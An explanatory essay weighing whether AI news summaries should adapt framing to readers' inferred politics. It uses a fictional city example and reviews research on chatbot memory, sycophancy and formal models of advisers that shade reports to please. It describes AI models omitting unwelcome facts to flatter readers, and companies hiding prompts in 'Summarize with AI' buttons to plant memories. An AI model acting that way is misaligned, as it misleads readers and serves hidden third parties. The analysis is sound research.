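# Should AI news summaries adapt their framing to a reader's inferred political views?

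## What it means to adapt a news summary to a reader's politics

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to keep up with the news. A user asks what happened in some dispute, and the assistant reads a few reports and writes a short summary. Unlike a newspaper, which prints one version of a contested story for all its readers, an assistant writes a new version each time somebody asks. Many assistants now also keep information about a user between conversations, sometimes enough to guess how that person votes. It is therefore technically easy for an assistant to give a conservative and a progressive different accounts of the same event. People disagree about whether assistants should do this, and the debate quickly becomes confused unless a few terms are defined first.

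Framing is the choice of which true facts to put first, stress or leave out, and in what words, to encourage one interpretation of a story over another. Slant is the degree to which a text favours one political side, and researchers usually express it as a score on a left-right or party scale. Two reports can differ in framing without differing in slant. For example, a report on a flood can follow one family through the week or focus on the budget for the levees, and neither version need lean toward a party. Slant can also come from false statements, but hardly anyone defends changing the facts to suit a reader, so the hard cases are those where every sentence is true.

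### Where personalization can happen

*News Consumption in the Digital Age*, by the economists Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three "margins" at which a news provider can tailor what a reader gets. Selection is the choice of which stories appear. Software personalized this well before chatbots. Google News was already recommending articles based on readers' click histories in 2007. Presentation is how the provider packages an article, for instance with a different headline or photograph, while the reporting stays the same. Generation is rewriting the article itself for a particular reader, which was too expensive to do at scale before language models. The paper separates the three margins because personalization might help readers at one and harm them at another.

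An AI summary is mainly a case of generation, but the other margins still apply. An assistant that searches the web also selects which reports to read. Capozza and colleagues cite work by Braghieri and others, who trained a measure of slant on expert ratings and applied it to nearly all the hard news that the 100 most-visited US outlets published online in 2019. Differences between outlets accounted for about 33% of the variation in slant, and differences between articles from the same outlet accounted for the remaining 67%. So an assistant could use the same list of trusted outlets for everyone and still give two readers material with quite different slants.

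Generation also removes a safeguard, because readers no longer share a common text unless they follow the links to the sources. With selection and presentation, someone who clicks on a headline written for people like them still reaches the same article as everyone else.

### One story, three true summaries

Calder is a fictional city, and so is everything that follows about it. Suppose that reporters have established these twelve facts:

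1. On Monday the president ordered 800 National Guard troops to Calder, a city of 600,000.
2. The order runs for 60 days and gives the troops one task, guarding federal buildings.
3. The governor objected to the order and sued to stop it.
4. A federal judge will hear the suit on Friday.
5. In the ten days before the order, protesters set fire to two police cars and broke into the federal courthouse.
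6. Eleven police officers suffered injuries at protests in those ten days.
7. Police made no arrests at 26 of the 31 protests in the same period.
8. Violent crime in Calder fell 14% over the past year.
9. Calder's murder rate is twice the national average.
10. The association of downtown shop owners had asked for troops.
11. The deployment will cost about $21 million.
12. In a poll of residents, 47% opposed the deployment and 46% supported it.

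The default summary is the one that the system writes when it has no cue about the reader. It might run like this, with the numbers of the facts in brackets:

> On Monday, the president ordered 800 National Guard troops to Calder for 60 days to guard federal buildings (1, 2). In the ten days before the order, protesters set fire to two police cars and broke into the federal courthouse, though police made no arrests at 26 of the 31 protests (5, 7). Downtown shop owners had asked for troops. The governor has sued to stop the deployment, and a judge will hear the case on Friday (3, 4, 10). A poll found residents almost evenly split (12).

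Now suppose that the system guesses that the reader supports the president:

> The president has ordered 800 National Guard troops to protect federal buildings in Calder after ten days of unrest (1, 2, 5). Protesters torched two police cars and broke into the federal courthouse, and eleven police officers were injured (5, 6). Downtown shop owners had asked for troops in a city whose murder rate is twice the national average (9, 10). The governor has sued to stop the deployment (3).

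And for a reader whom the system takes for an opponent:

> The president is sending 800 troops into Calder for 60 days over the governor's objection, at a cost of about $21 million (1, 2, 3, 11). Violent crime in the city fell 14% over the past year, and police made no arrests at 26 of the 31 protests in the ten days before the order (7, 8). The governor has sued, and a judge will hear the case on Friday (3, 4). In a poll, more residents opposed the deployment than supported it (12).

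A fact-checker who compared both tilted versions with the list would find nothing false. Yet the supporter's version leaves out the falling crime and the peaceful protests, while the opponent's leaves out the burning cars, the injured officers and any explanation of what the troops are for. The two versions share little beyond the order and the governor's lawsuit. Word choice ("torched", "unrest", "into Calder") creates some of the tilt, but most of it comes from what each version omits.

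The sentence about the poll comes closest to being inaccurate. It reports the numbers correctly but makes a one-point gap sound decisive. Accuracy may well have to include not misleading people, in which case a summary like that isn't really accurate. But someone would still have to decide which omissions mislead, and supporters and opponents of the deployment will disagree about that.

The default summary is not necessarily neutral either. It leaves out the injured officers, the murder rate, the fall in crime and the cost, and an editor could object to any of these omissions. But whether the default is fair is a separate question from whether the system departs from it when given a hint about the reader, and a system can fail on either one alone. For example, a summary that leans left but is identical for every reader is slanted without being adapted.

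### Adapting to a reader without adapting to their politics

Much of what people want from a personalized summary has nothing to do with politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers a survey of people in 45 markets who get news from chatbots. Of these, 34% use chatbots to summarize news, 30% use them to make it easier to understand, and 33% give translation into their preferred language as a reason for using them. A reader of the Calder story might want it in Spanish, in forty words, or with a line explaining that the National Guard normally answers to state governors. Supporters and opponents of the deployment could equally want any of these.

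The separation is less clean in practice. A forty-word summary has room for only three or four of the twelve facts, so whoever shortens it must choose which to keep, and that choice can favor one side. Adding background can do the same, since a paragraph on earlier riots and a paragraph on earlier court rulings against deployments are both "context". A workable test is to imagine another reader with the same language, patience and knowledge but the opposite politics. If that reader would have received the same facts with the same weight, the adaptation was not political.

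An inferred view is a political position that the system guesses from cues, whereas a requested perspective is an angle that the reader explicitly asks for, as in "how would a supporter of the deployment tell this story?" *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a user who asks ChatGPT to be "super woke" should get that, which is something like a requested perspective. Unlike readers who ask for an angle, readers whose politics the system has guessed may not realize that the summary has one.

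In a fairly common case between these, a user mentions being a Republican while asking about something else, such as how to register for a primary. The statement is true and the user volunteered it, but it contains no instruction about news. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on ChatGPT's memory, sorts preferences into instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences (a user who lives near San Francisco should see local options). It is not obvious which category party membership belongs in. Knowing that a user is vegetarian helps an assistant suggest useful dinners, but knowing the user's party helps it guess which account of Calder they might like, which is different from knowing which facts they need.

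### How cues reach the model

A cue is anything that hints at a reader's politics. Before an assistant answers, the product assembles one long text for the model from the developer's instructions, whatever the product has stored about the user, the conversation so far, any web pages the assistant has fetched, and the newest question. Anything in that text can affect the answer. A cue has an effect by getting into the text, which can happen in several ways.

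The most immediate cue to a reader's politics is the wording of their question. "Why is the president occupying Calder?" and "Are the troops getting the riots under control?" are about the same deployment, but each reveals a good deal about the person asking. This cue is available even when the reader is a first-time user with no account. It is also the hardest to separate from a legitimate request, because answering the two questions takes somewhat different facts.

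A stated identity, such as "as a gun owner" or "I'm a union organizer", comes next. The user may mention it to get a better answer or may just talk that way. Custom instructions are notes that a user writes once in the settings and that the product attaches to every later conversation. Some request a perspective ("give me the news from a libertarian point of view"). Others describe the user's job, faith or family, leaving the model to infer the user's politics.

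Memory carries information from earlier conversations into new answers. ChatGPT's first version, from April 2024, saved short notes during a conversation, mostly after a strong prompt such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out what seems useful from past chats. The 2026 version builds the whole memory that way. Users can read and correct the highlights on a summary page, but OpenAI's help pages also list saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps as places where personal information can be stored. OpenAI warns there that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

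Users deliberately add very little of what ChatGPT remembers about them, on the best available count. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained copies of their data under European data protection law (the GDPR) and donated their conversations. These contained 2,050 memory entries. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%, and no detected instruction in the other 96%. A keyword search will miss requests in unusual wording, so the true share created without a request is probably a little lower, but the search would have to miss a great many requests to change the overall result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in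 ChatGPT, reports nearly the same share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates.

Dash and colleagues classed 28% of the entries as personal data in the GDPR's broad sense, which includes names. Only 7% fell into the law's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions, and health was the most common kind. CJR applied the word "sensitive" to the 28%, which overstates the sensitive share. Still, 54% of the participants had at least one special-category entry, although OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

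ChatGPT sometimes stores preferences that users never stated, which may be the more worrying finding for news. When one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", it stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a decent guess, but guessing this way about politics is less safe. If a student asks for the best arguments for gun control in order to rebut them in a debate, ChatGPT could record the opposite of the student's position. Most entries were better grounded. An AI judge rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. But the entries come from the older system of saved notes. In the newer system, memories normally form through a background process that draws conclusions from many conversations, so counting which ones users asked for no longer means very much.

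Outsiders can also plant material in a model's memory. CJR reports that Microsoft security researchers found 31 companies trying to hide prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The hidden text was meant to make the model remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. These cases were commercial, but the technique could also serve other purposes.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found slightly more slant in answers with memory on. It also notes that models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. A name can suggest ethnicity or sex, and a location can suggest how the neighbours vote, but these are poor guides to any one person's politics. In a district that splits 70 to 30, a system that assumes everyone votes with the majority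 is wrong about three people in ten.

### Why a model would act on a cue

Models adapt their answers to cues about the user partly because developers want them to use what they know about the user. OpenAI tests its memory system with prompts that depend on stored facts, and the model scores well when it uses them correctly, for instance by offering vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian. A model that has learned to tailor recipes this way could easily tailor news about tariffs to a reader's politics, unless the developer takes care to prevent it.

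The other part is sycophancy, a model's tendency to match what it infers the user believes or wants to hear. Training on human approval can produce it unintentionally. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them over equally good answers that don't, agreement raises the predicted score. Repeated adjustment then strengthens whatever makes the assistant agree, including its ability to work out what the user thinks. In support of that premise, CJR describes a paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again. The paper calls this a "perverse incentive" for developers. CJR also reports that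 researchers at MIT and Penn State use the term "perspective sycophancy" when a model mirrors a user's values or political beliefs.

This could be hard to catch in a news summary. If an assistant told opponents of the Calder deployment that no cars had burned, the claim would fail a fact-check, and training can penalize that. But a summary that left out the burned cars would pass, and may well earn a better rating.

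### How many people get news this way

Estimates of how many Americans get news from AI range from a few percent to most of the population, depending on what the survey counts. In the most recent survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in August 2026, 3% of US adults said they get news from AI chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The headline figure of 15% combines "often" and "sometimes", and is up from 9% in 2025. Including "rarely" raises it to 35%. Only 1% prefer to get their news from chatbots.

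The form of the question matters as much as the threshold. In another Pew survey, conducted in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots to get news, yes or no. Of these users, 27% said yes, which comes to 13% of all adults. That is far below 35%, and growth over six months cannot account for the gap, because the share was already 25% in 2025 on Pew's question with the four frequency options. People who occasionally get news from a chatbot apparently answer "rarely" when that option exists and "no" when it does not.

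The Reuters Institute instead asks about use in the past week. Across its markets worldwide, 10% had used a chatbot for news, up from 7% a year before, and 1% called AI their main source. The trade publication Press Gazette noted that the institute's figures show no rise in the UK or the US. This may still be consistent with Pew's findings, because most of Pew's increase is in "sometimes" and "rarely", and people can move into those groups without using a chatbot for news in any given week.

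These numbers leave out search engines. In the August survey, Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% say they read them. Many of those searches are about recipes or plumbing, and Google turns its summaries off for some breaking news but leaves them on for background questions about the same events. Even so, more people probably encounter an AI account of a political dispute on a search page than in a chatbot.

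Election surveys vary even more widely. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms in mid-October. The local outlet FingerLakes1.com, in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), reported that the share in the same Pew survey was 15% among chatbot users, 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Among people who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

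Other surveys give higher figures than Pew's 8%. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% do at least occasionally. Verasight's question covered all of politics and any frequency of use, while Pew's covered one election. In May, the newsletter caucusai reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. That figure measures intention rather than use, and the pollster recruited the sample through online ads and text messages. The Center for Information Technology Policy gives a range of 8% to 40% for election use, "depending on how you ask".

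Young people and people at either end of the political spectrum are more likely to use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute finds that 17% of the youngest age group do so weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. The figure is 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right. People at either end probably also reveal the most about their politics in their conversations with chatbots.

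## The arguments for and against adapting

Most arguments for and against adapting combine a value, such as respect for readers, with a factual claim about how readers or models behave. The two sides share many of the values, so much of their disagreement is about the facts.

### Reasons to adapt

Some readers reject facts stated in the other side's language. A supporter of the Calder deployment might stop reading at "over the governor's objection", yet accept that police made no arrests at 26 of the 31 protests if the summary gave the police credit for it. If wording has this effect, and an assistant can tell which wording a reader will accept, then adapting it leaves readers better informed. This is the most public-spirited argument for adapting. Experiments on moral reframing, or recasting a message in terms of its audience's own values, bear directly on whether wording has this effect.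 Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for a related "spoonful of sugar" effect, in which flattery from a chatbot makes critical information easier to accept, and found little sign of one. But they studied advice about decisions, and news may be different.

Even if the effect is real, it justifies only changing the wording around an unwelcome fact so that the reader takes the fact in. Both tilted Calder summaries go further and leave the unwelcome facts out.

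People also choose newspapers and television channels by their slant, and hardly anyone thinks a progressive does wrong by subscribing to a progressive paper. An assistant that supplies the slant readers would have chosen seems to do nothing new. But the comparison is weaker when the assistant infers that slant, because a subscriber picks the paper, knows its reputation and can cancel. In Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who also consults for Meta, thinks users should declare a political perspective and models should not guess one for them.

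The comparison also assumes people want the same thing from an assistant as from a newspaper. Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gives some reason to doubt this. Democrats in their study leaned toward left-wing answers and Republicans toward right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most. Some people may well turn to an assistant because they are tired of slanted outlets.

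A more principled argument for adapting is that it respects adults' right to decide what to read. On this view, a provider that overrides readers' preferences for the good of democracy is being paternalistic. The legal scholar Natali Helberger examines this view in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), a study of the software that picks articles for each reader. She writes that news media have at least two jobs in a democracy. They inform citizens, and they maintain a public forum where people with different ideas meet and argue. Personalization can help inform people while damaging the forum, and theories of democracy differ on how much each job matters.

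Liberal theories, in Helberger's account, are the most permissive about personalization. They treat elections as the central democratic moment, so citizens must know enough to vote but may otherwise read what they like, even if it is all entertainment. Some liberal theorists ask only that the media work like a burglar alarm and alert people to acute problems. A recommender built on these ideas could favour popular opinions and would not have to give all views equal space.

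Yet Helberger attaches conditions that an assistant has trouble meeting when it guesses a reader's politics. The software must carry out what users actually want, but it can misread their signals. It must not manipulate their political choices, which would endanger liberal democracy, and nobody should intentionally exclude an opinion. Helberger also suggests that a news site could put the minimum that everyone needs on its general pages and treat recommendations as an extra. An assistant has no general pages, so if a sixty-word summary leaves out the burned police cars, the reader won't come across them further down. The appeal to preferences therefore works much better for a requested perspective than for an inferred view, because the reader may not have the preference that the system infers.

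### Whether a neutral version exists

The remaining argument for adapting is that a single default summary may itself be biased. If it leans left, giving it to everybody favours the left, and an assistant that adjusts to each reader might treat people more evenly. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer that gives some support to the premise that defaults lean left. More than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

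Those models are long out of date, and some of the evidence for a left lean may be an artefact of how researchers measure it, often with fixed questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, link the results to sycophancy, in which a model adapts its answers to the kind of person who seems to be running the test. If they are right, this sycophancy produces part of the lean that people cite as a reason for adapting summaries to readers.

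If the default framing leans to one side, that is a reason to fix it for everyone. Tailoring would give conservatives a version they like better but leave everyone else with the faulty one. In the research described in Harrison's article, simply prompting models to take a neutral stance produced answers that users considered less biased and of higher quality.

Defenders of adapting can reply that nobody can fix the default, because no neutral version exists. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give several reasons to believe this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. The ideal of neutrality already favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, since moderates hold it. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because a developer's intentions are hidden and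 the consequences of an answer are uncertain. Finally, models learn from text and ratings produced by people with political views, and a model that is balanced on average can still give individual answers that are biased.

These points apply to Calder. "The president ordered 800 troops to guard federal buildings" repeats the government's description of the purpose, but leaving the purpose out would hide something readers need. Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality can be approximated. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it comes in degrees, and they list eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, sidestep the question, present all reasonable viewpoints or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user, or come with public documentation of its leanings. A market can contain many systems with different slants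 for users to compare.

Two of the eight correspond almost exactly to the choice about summaries. Under uniform neutrality, a system gives consistent answers whoever is asking. Fisher and colleagues write this as $M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$, where $M$ is the system, $x$ is the question, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of information about the user. This is close to invariance, which means that a summary's political content stays the same when only the cue about the reader changes, but it also covers consistency across topics, such as describing Trump and Obama with similar sentiment. Under reflective neutrality, the system mirrors each user's bias. Fisher and colleagues rate both approaches well on usefulness and clarity. They rate uniform neutrality well on safety and fairness but poorly on user agency, and reflective neutrality the opposite way on all three.

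Calling the mirroring neutral is a stretch. The term comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. The patient knows the thought is their own, but someone who asks what happened in Calder takes the answer as a report of what happened there.

The impossibility argument is also a weaker case for adapting than it first seems, because if no summary is neutral, tailored ones aren't either. A default summary that leans one way at least reaches everyone in the same form, so people who object to its lean can challenge it publicly. Hall concedes that neutrality is "not a panacea", because a careful middle position can reinforce the status quo, and some matters of fact or principle should outweigh how slanted an answer seems to users.

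Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose building models that represent many viewpoints, which is another way to be fair without claiming to be neutral. They define three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, where an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or if significant parts of the population agree with it. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully take on a particular perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

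Distributional pluralism suits simulated opinion surveys better than news. For Calder, it would assign each reader a story at random, regardless of their identity or politics. About 47% would get the opponents' story and 46% the supporters', so nearly everyone would get a slanted summary.

### Reasons to give everyone the same account

Citizens who make decisions together need some facts in common. Two people can argue about whether the troops should be in Calder if both know that protesters burned two police cars and that most of the protests ended without an arrest. If each knows only one of these facts, they will probably spend the argument accusing each other of making things up.

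The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known version of this worry in the book *Republic.com*. According to the summary that introduces Carnegie Council's *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), the internet might weaken democracy because it lets citizens isolate themselves among people who share their views. In Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, Sunstein argues that besides free speech, a healthy democracy needs people to encounter ideas they did not choose and may dislike, and to have "shared communications experiences that unify people across differences". Unlike the general-interest newspapers and broadcasters that used to supply both, a tailored summary supplies neither, even though the reader may have asked for the general picture.

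One argument against adapting depends on the factual premise that separate accounts push people apart, or at least make it harder for them to deal with each other. Sunstein cites American judges, whose split between Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% on mixed panels and 30% on single-party panels. That is real evidence about like-minded company, but judges on a panel talk to one another for weeks, while a reader spends half a minute on a summary. Field experiments on filter bubbles are a closer test. According to a reply to Sunstein in Boston Review, the concern is exaggerated because people also share experiences in everyday life, and may be sharing more of them than before. This is fair for the residents of Calder, who can see the soldiers for themselves, but people a thousand miles away also vote for president, and they know only what they have read or heard.

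Some theorists would also question the goal. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticizes research on recommenders for relying on liberal and deliberative theories, which focus on resolving disagreements rationally, and for neglecting agonism, a tradition that regards conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of politics. An agonist might not want one agreed account of Calder. But opponents who never hear each other's case can hardly contest it, so agonism offers little support for tailoring summaries without telling readers.

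Omission creates a more specific problem, because readers can't adjust for a missing fact the way they can for a loaded word they see. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses what happens when a chatbot supplies only examples that fit a user's hypothesis. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule for numbers. If the rule is "any even number" and someone guesses "multiples of four", then 8, 12 and 20 all fit the rule but also seem to confirm the wrong guess, so the person grows more certain of it. Participants who received random examples of the true rule saw numbers they did not expect.

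Every summary omits things, and the default version of Calder leaves out the murder rate for everyone. But when thousands of people read the same summary, somebody who knows about the murder rate is likely to notice and complain. Tailoring weakens this check, which is already hard to apply to AI assistants. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, language models do not give the same answer every time or to every person, their answers are ephemeral, and researchers usually cannot see past ones.

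A related objection concerns consent. An assistant that adjusts its emphasis to a guess about a reader's politics without telling the reader is influencing them by a method they cannot see and might reject. An audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory shifts answers in about this way, slightly and mainly through emphasis. One reply is that slight influences do no harm. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, should lower estimates of what a few tilted summaries can do.

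A persuasion experiment that finds no change in readers' views cannot rule out the likelier harm from a tailored summary, which is that readers keep views that a fuller account would have changed. The objection about consent would still apply if tailoring had no effect, just as reading someone's diary is wrong even if nothing in it is interesting.

The system may also guess wrong, for example by assuming that a gun owner is conservative when they are progressive. Even a correct label can mislead, because people who share it disagree on many issues. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad attributes risks stereotyping people and "flattening" their views.

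How often this happens depends on which cues a model uses. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 lower house election and asked for voting advice. Changing a profile's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its demographics moved them by only 0.5 to 7. So demographic stereotypes had little effect on these models' advice when they also had the voter's policy positions. But all five recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, which closely resembles the flattening that Sorensen and colleagues describe.

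Developers will probably get better at inferring readers' political views, which would weaken the objection about wrong guesses. Better inference would not address the objection about consent, though, and a system that always guessed correctly would make it even rarer for readers with different politics to share the same account of the news.

### A model of an adviser that wants to please

The last objection is that tailoring rewards agreement at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval can push models toward agreement, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were, on average, 49% more likely than a human to affirm a user's point of view. A developer could instead reward something else, such as how many facts readers can recall a day later. The objection therefore depends on what systems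 optimize, and economists have begun to work out the effects of optimizing for different things.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI advising an individual. The AI has better information about a fact that affects the individual's welfare, which in Calder could be how much the troops reduce violence. The AI's goals are accuracy and the individual's perceived welfare, roughly how well things seem to that person to be going. It therefore has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the individual would like to believe.

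In their model, Egorov and Sonin separate two things that people usually lump together as "politics": what somebody would like to be true (their preferences) and what they already expect (their prior beliefs). A supporter of the president may hope that the deployment works and also expect it to, or may hope so but have doubts. Egorov and Sonin find that distortion is milder when preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and that it has the largest consequences when they diverge. This contradicts the usual account of echo chambers, in which distortion should be worst for supporters who both hope for and expect success.

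A small calculation, much simpler than their model, gives the intuition. Rate the troops' effect on violence from 0 to 10, and suppose that the truth is 4. Ana and Ben would both like it to be 8. Ana already expects 8, whereas Ben expects 4. Each of them ends up believing the average of what they expected and what the AI reports. After an honest report of 4, Ana would believe 6 and Ben would believe 4. Ben is further from the belief he would like to hold, so the AI can please him more by shading the truth. Suppose that it chooses its report $m$ to make this sum as small as possible:

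$$(m-4)^2 + \tfrac{4}{3}\,(q-8)^2$$

Here $q$ is what the reader ends up believing, so the first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes disappointing the reader. (The weight of 4/3 keeps the answers round.) The best report is 5 for Ana and 6 for Ben. Ana finishes at 6.5, half a point higher than an honest report would have left her. Ben finishes at 5, a full point higher, although he was right to begin with. The AI has little reason to slant Ana's report because her own belief already leans toward what she wants to hear.

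A less obvious problem, also present in the calculation, is that tilted reports respond less to the facts. If the truth were 5 instead of 4, each report would rise by only three-quarters of a point, because part of the report tracks the reader's hopes. In Egorov and Sonin's model, sophisticated people anticipate the tilt and filter out its predictable political part, but they still learn less than they could because the AI's messages are less responsive to the facts. People who underestimate the AI's incentive to tilt fare worse. They mistake accommodation for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts, which leads to polarization and radicalization. People who know more to start with get more informative and less tilted advice. Greater sophistication can help people interpret advice while making the advice itself worse, so teaching users to be suspicious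 is only a partial remedy.

The paper's argument depends mainly on a few assumptions. The AI tilts toward what a person would like to believe only if it gives weight to perceived welfare and has cues about that person's preferences. The tilt damages factual beliefs because some people fail to see the AI's incentive to tilt. Whether a commercial assistant behaves as if it valued perceived welfare is an empirical question. The paper suggests investigating it by varying a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently, because telling an assistant only "I'm a Republican" hints at both at once.

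*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) offers another explanation of sycophancy, in which agreement itself is not rewarded. A company advertises how reliable its model is, but the user does not know whether the model is that reliable on the topic at hand. The company wants the model to look as good as advertised. Let $t$ be the difference between the model's honest estimate and the user's prior belief, and let $r(t)$ be the difference between the model's answer and that belief. The answer is sycophantic if $|r(t)| < |t|$ and exaggerated if $|r(t)| > |t|$.

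If users check all answers equally often, a model's best policy is to exaggerate. A well-informed source relies less on prior belief and gives bolder answers, so a weaker model imitates that boldness. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than answers close to their own beliefs, the best policy becomes sycophantic for at least some answers. How sycophantic it becomes depends on how reliable the model is on that topic, which could explain why sycophancy varies by subject.

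The two theories make different predictions about Ben, who expects 4 and hopes for 8. Egorov and Sonin's AI shifts its answer toward the 8 he hopes for, whereas Cheng and Reshidi's stays close to the 4 he expects. If a developer stopped rewarding approval, that would remove the incentive in Egorov and Sonin's model but not the one in Cheng and Reshidi's, which arises because people don't check what they already believe. Neither theory fits tailored news perfectly. Cheng and Reshidi's user learns the exact truth when she checks an answer, but a reader who checked the supporter's version of Calder sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong with it.

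*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents another, more pessimistic formal model, in which a sycophantic chatbot picks whichever response most raises the user's confidence in what she has just said, true or not. The conclusion in the title is that even people who update their beliefs perfectly can spiral into delusion.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots, at least, do not have this effect on most decisions. Their 1,500 participants faced choices in areas such as investing, sharing money and public policy, and said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had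 no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that these participants would move apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some sycophancy and adjust for it, much like the sophisticated individuals in Egorov and Sonin's model. Convergence was smaller among people who used AI less often. The chatbot also still gave plenty of opposing arguments, unlike the one-sided chatbot in the spiralling model.

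This is good news about using AI compared with not using it, but a policy on summaries depends on how tailored answers compare with untailored ones. The closest evidence in the experiment comes from a second chatbot, which the researchers prompted to be more sycophantic. It brought opposing participants together less than the ordinary chatbot did, though it did not drive them apart compared with no chat. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyed it less. If the same holds for news, tailoring loses some of the benefit of asking an AI, and developers may have less commercial reason than pessimists assume to make their products more agreeable.

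### Positions in between

Few people in this debate want an assistant that never adopts a perspective or defend unlimited tailoring without telling the reader. The compromises between these positions address different objections.

An assistant could adapt and tell the reader it has done so. Fisher and colleagues include this among their approximations, and they propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings on, for instance, economic and social questions. Disclosure answers the complaint about secrecy, and it may also reduce the influence of the tilt. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which general warnings about AI persuasion reduced the change in attitudes and beliefs by about 46%.

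About half of the effect remained, however, and Fisher and colleagues likewise caution that biased models can sway people who know about the bias. A warning may also make readers doubt the true and useful parts of a summary. Supporters of the deployment who see a label such as "adapted to your likely views" learn that something is missing, but not that violent crime fell 14%. Listing the missing facts in the label would be nearly the same as writing a fuller summary.

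Alternatively, an assistant could give everyone the main competing views, which is Overton pluralism in Sorensen and colleagues' terms and "reasonable pluralism" in Fisher's. For Calder, it might write:

> The president has ordered 800 National Guard troops to Calder for 60 days to guard federal buildings (1, 2). Supporters can point out that in the ten days before the order, protesters set fire to two police cars and broke into the federal courthouse, and eleven officers were injured at protests (5, 6). Opponents can point out that 26 of 31 protests had no arrests and that violent crime fell 14% over the past year (7, 8). A judge will hear the governor's lawsuit on Friday (3, 4).

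This version is no longer than the default and includes the facts that each tilted version left out. It answers most of the objections to tailoring, and models can already write this way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes the argument that longer chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives anyway, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to write this way.

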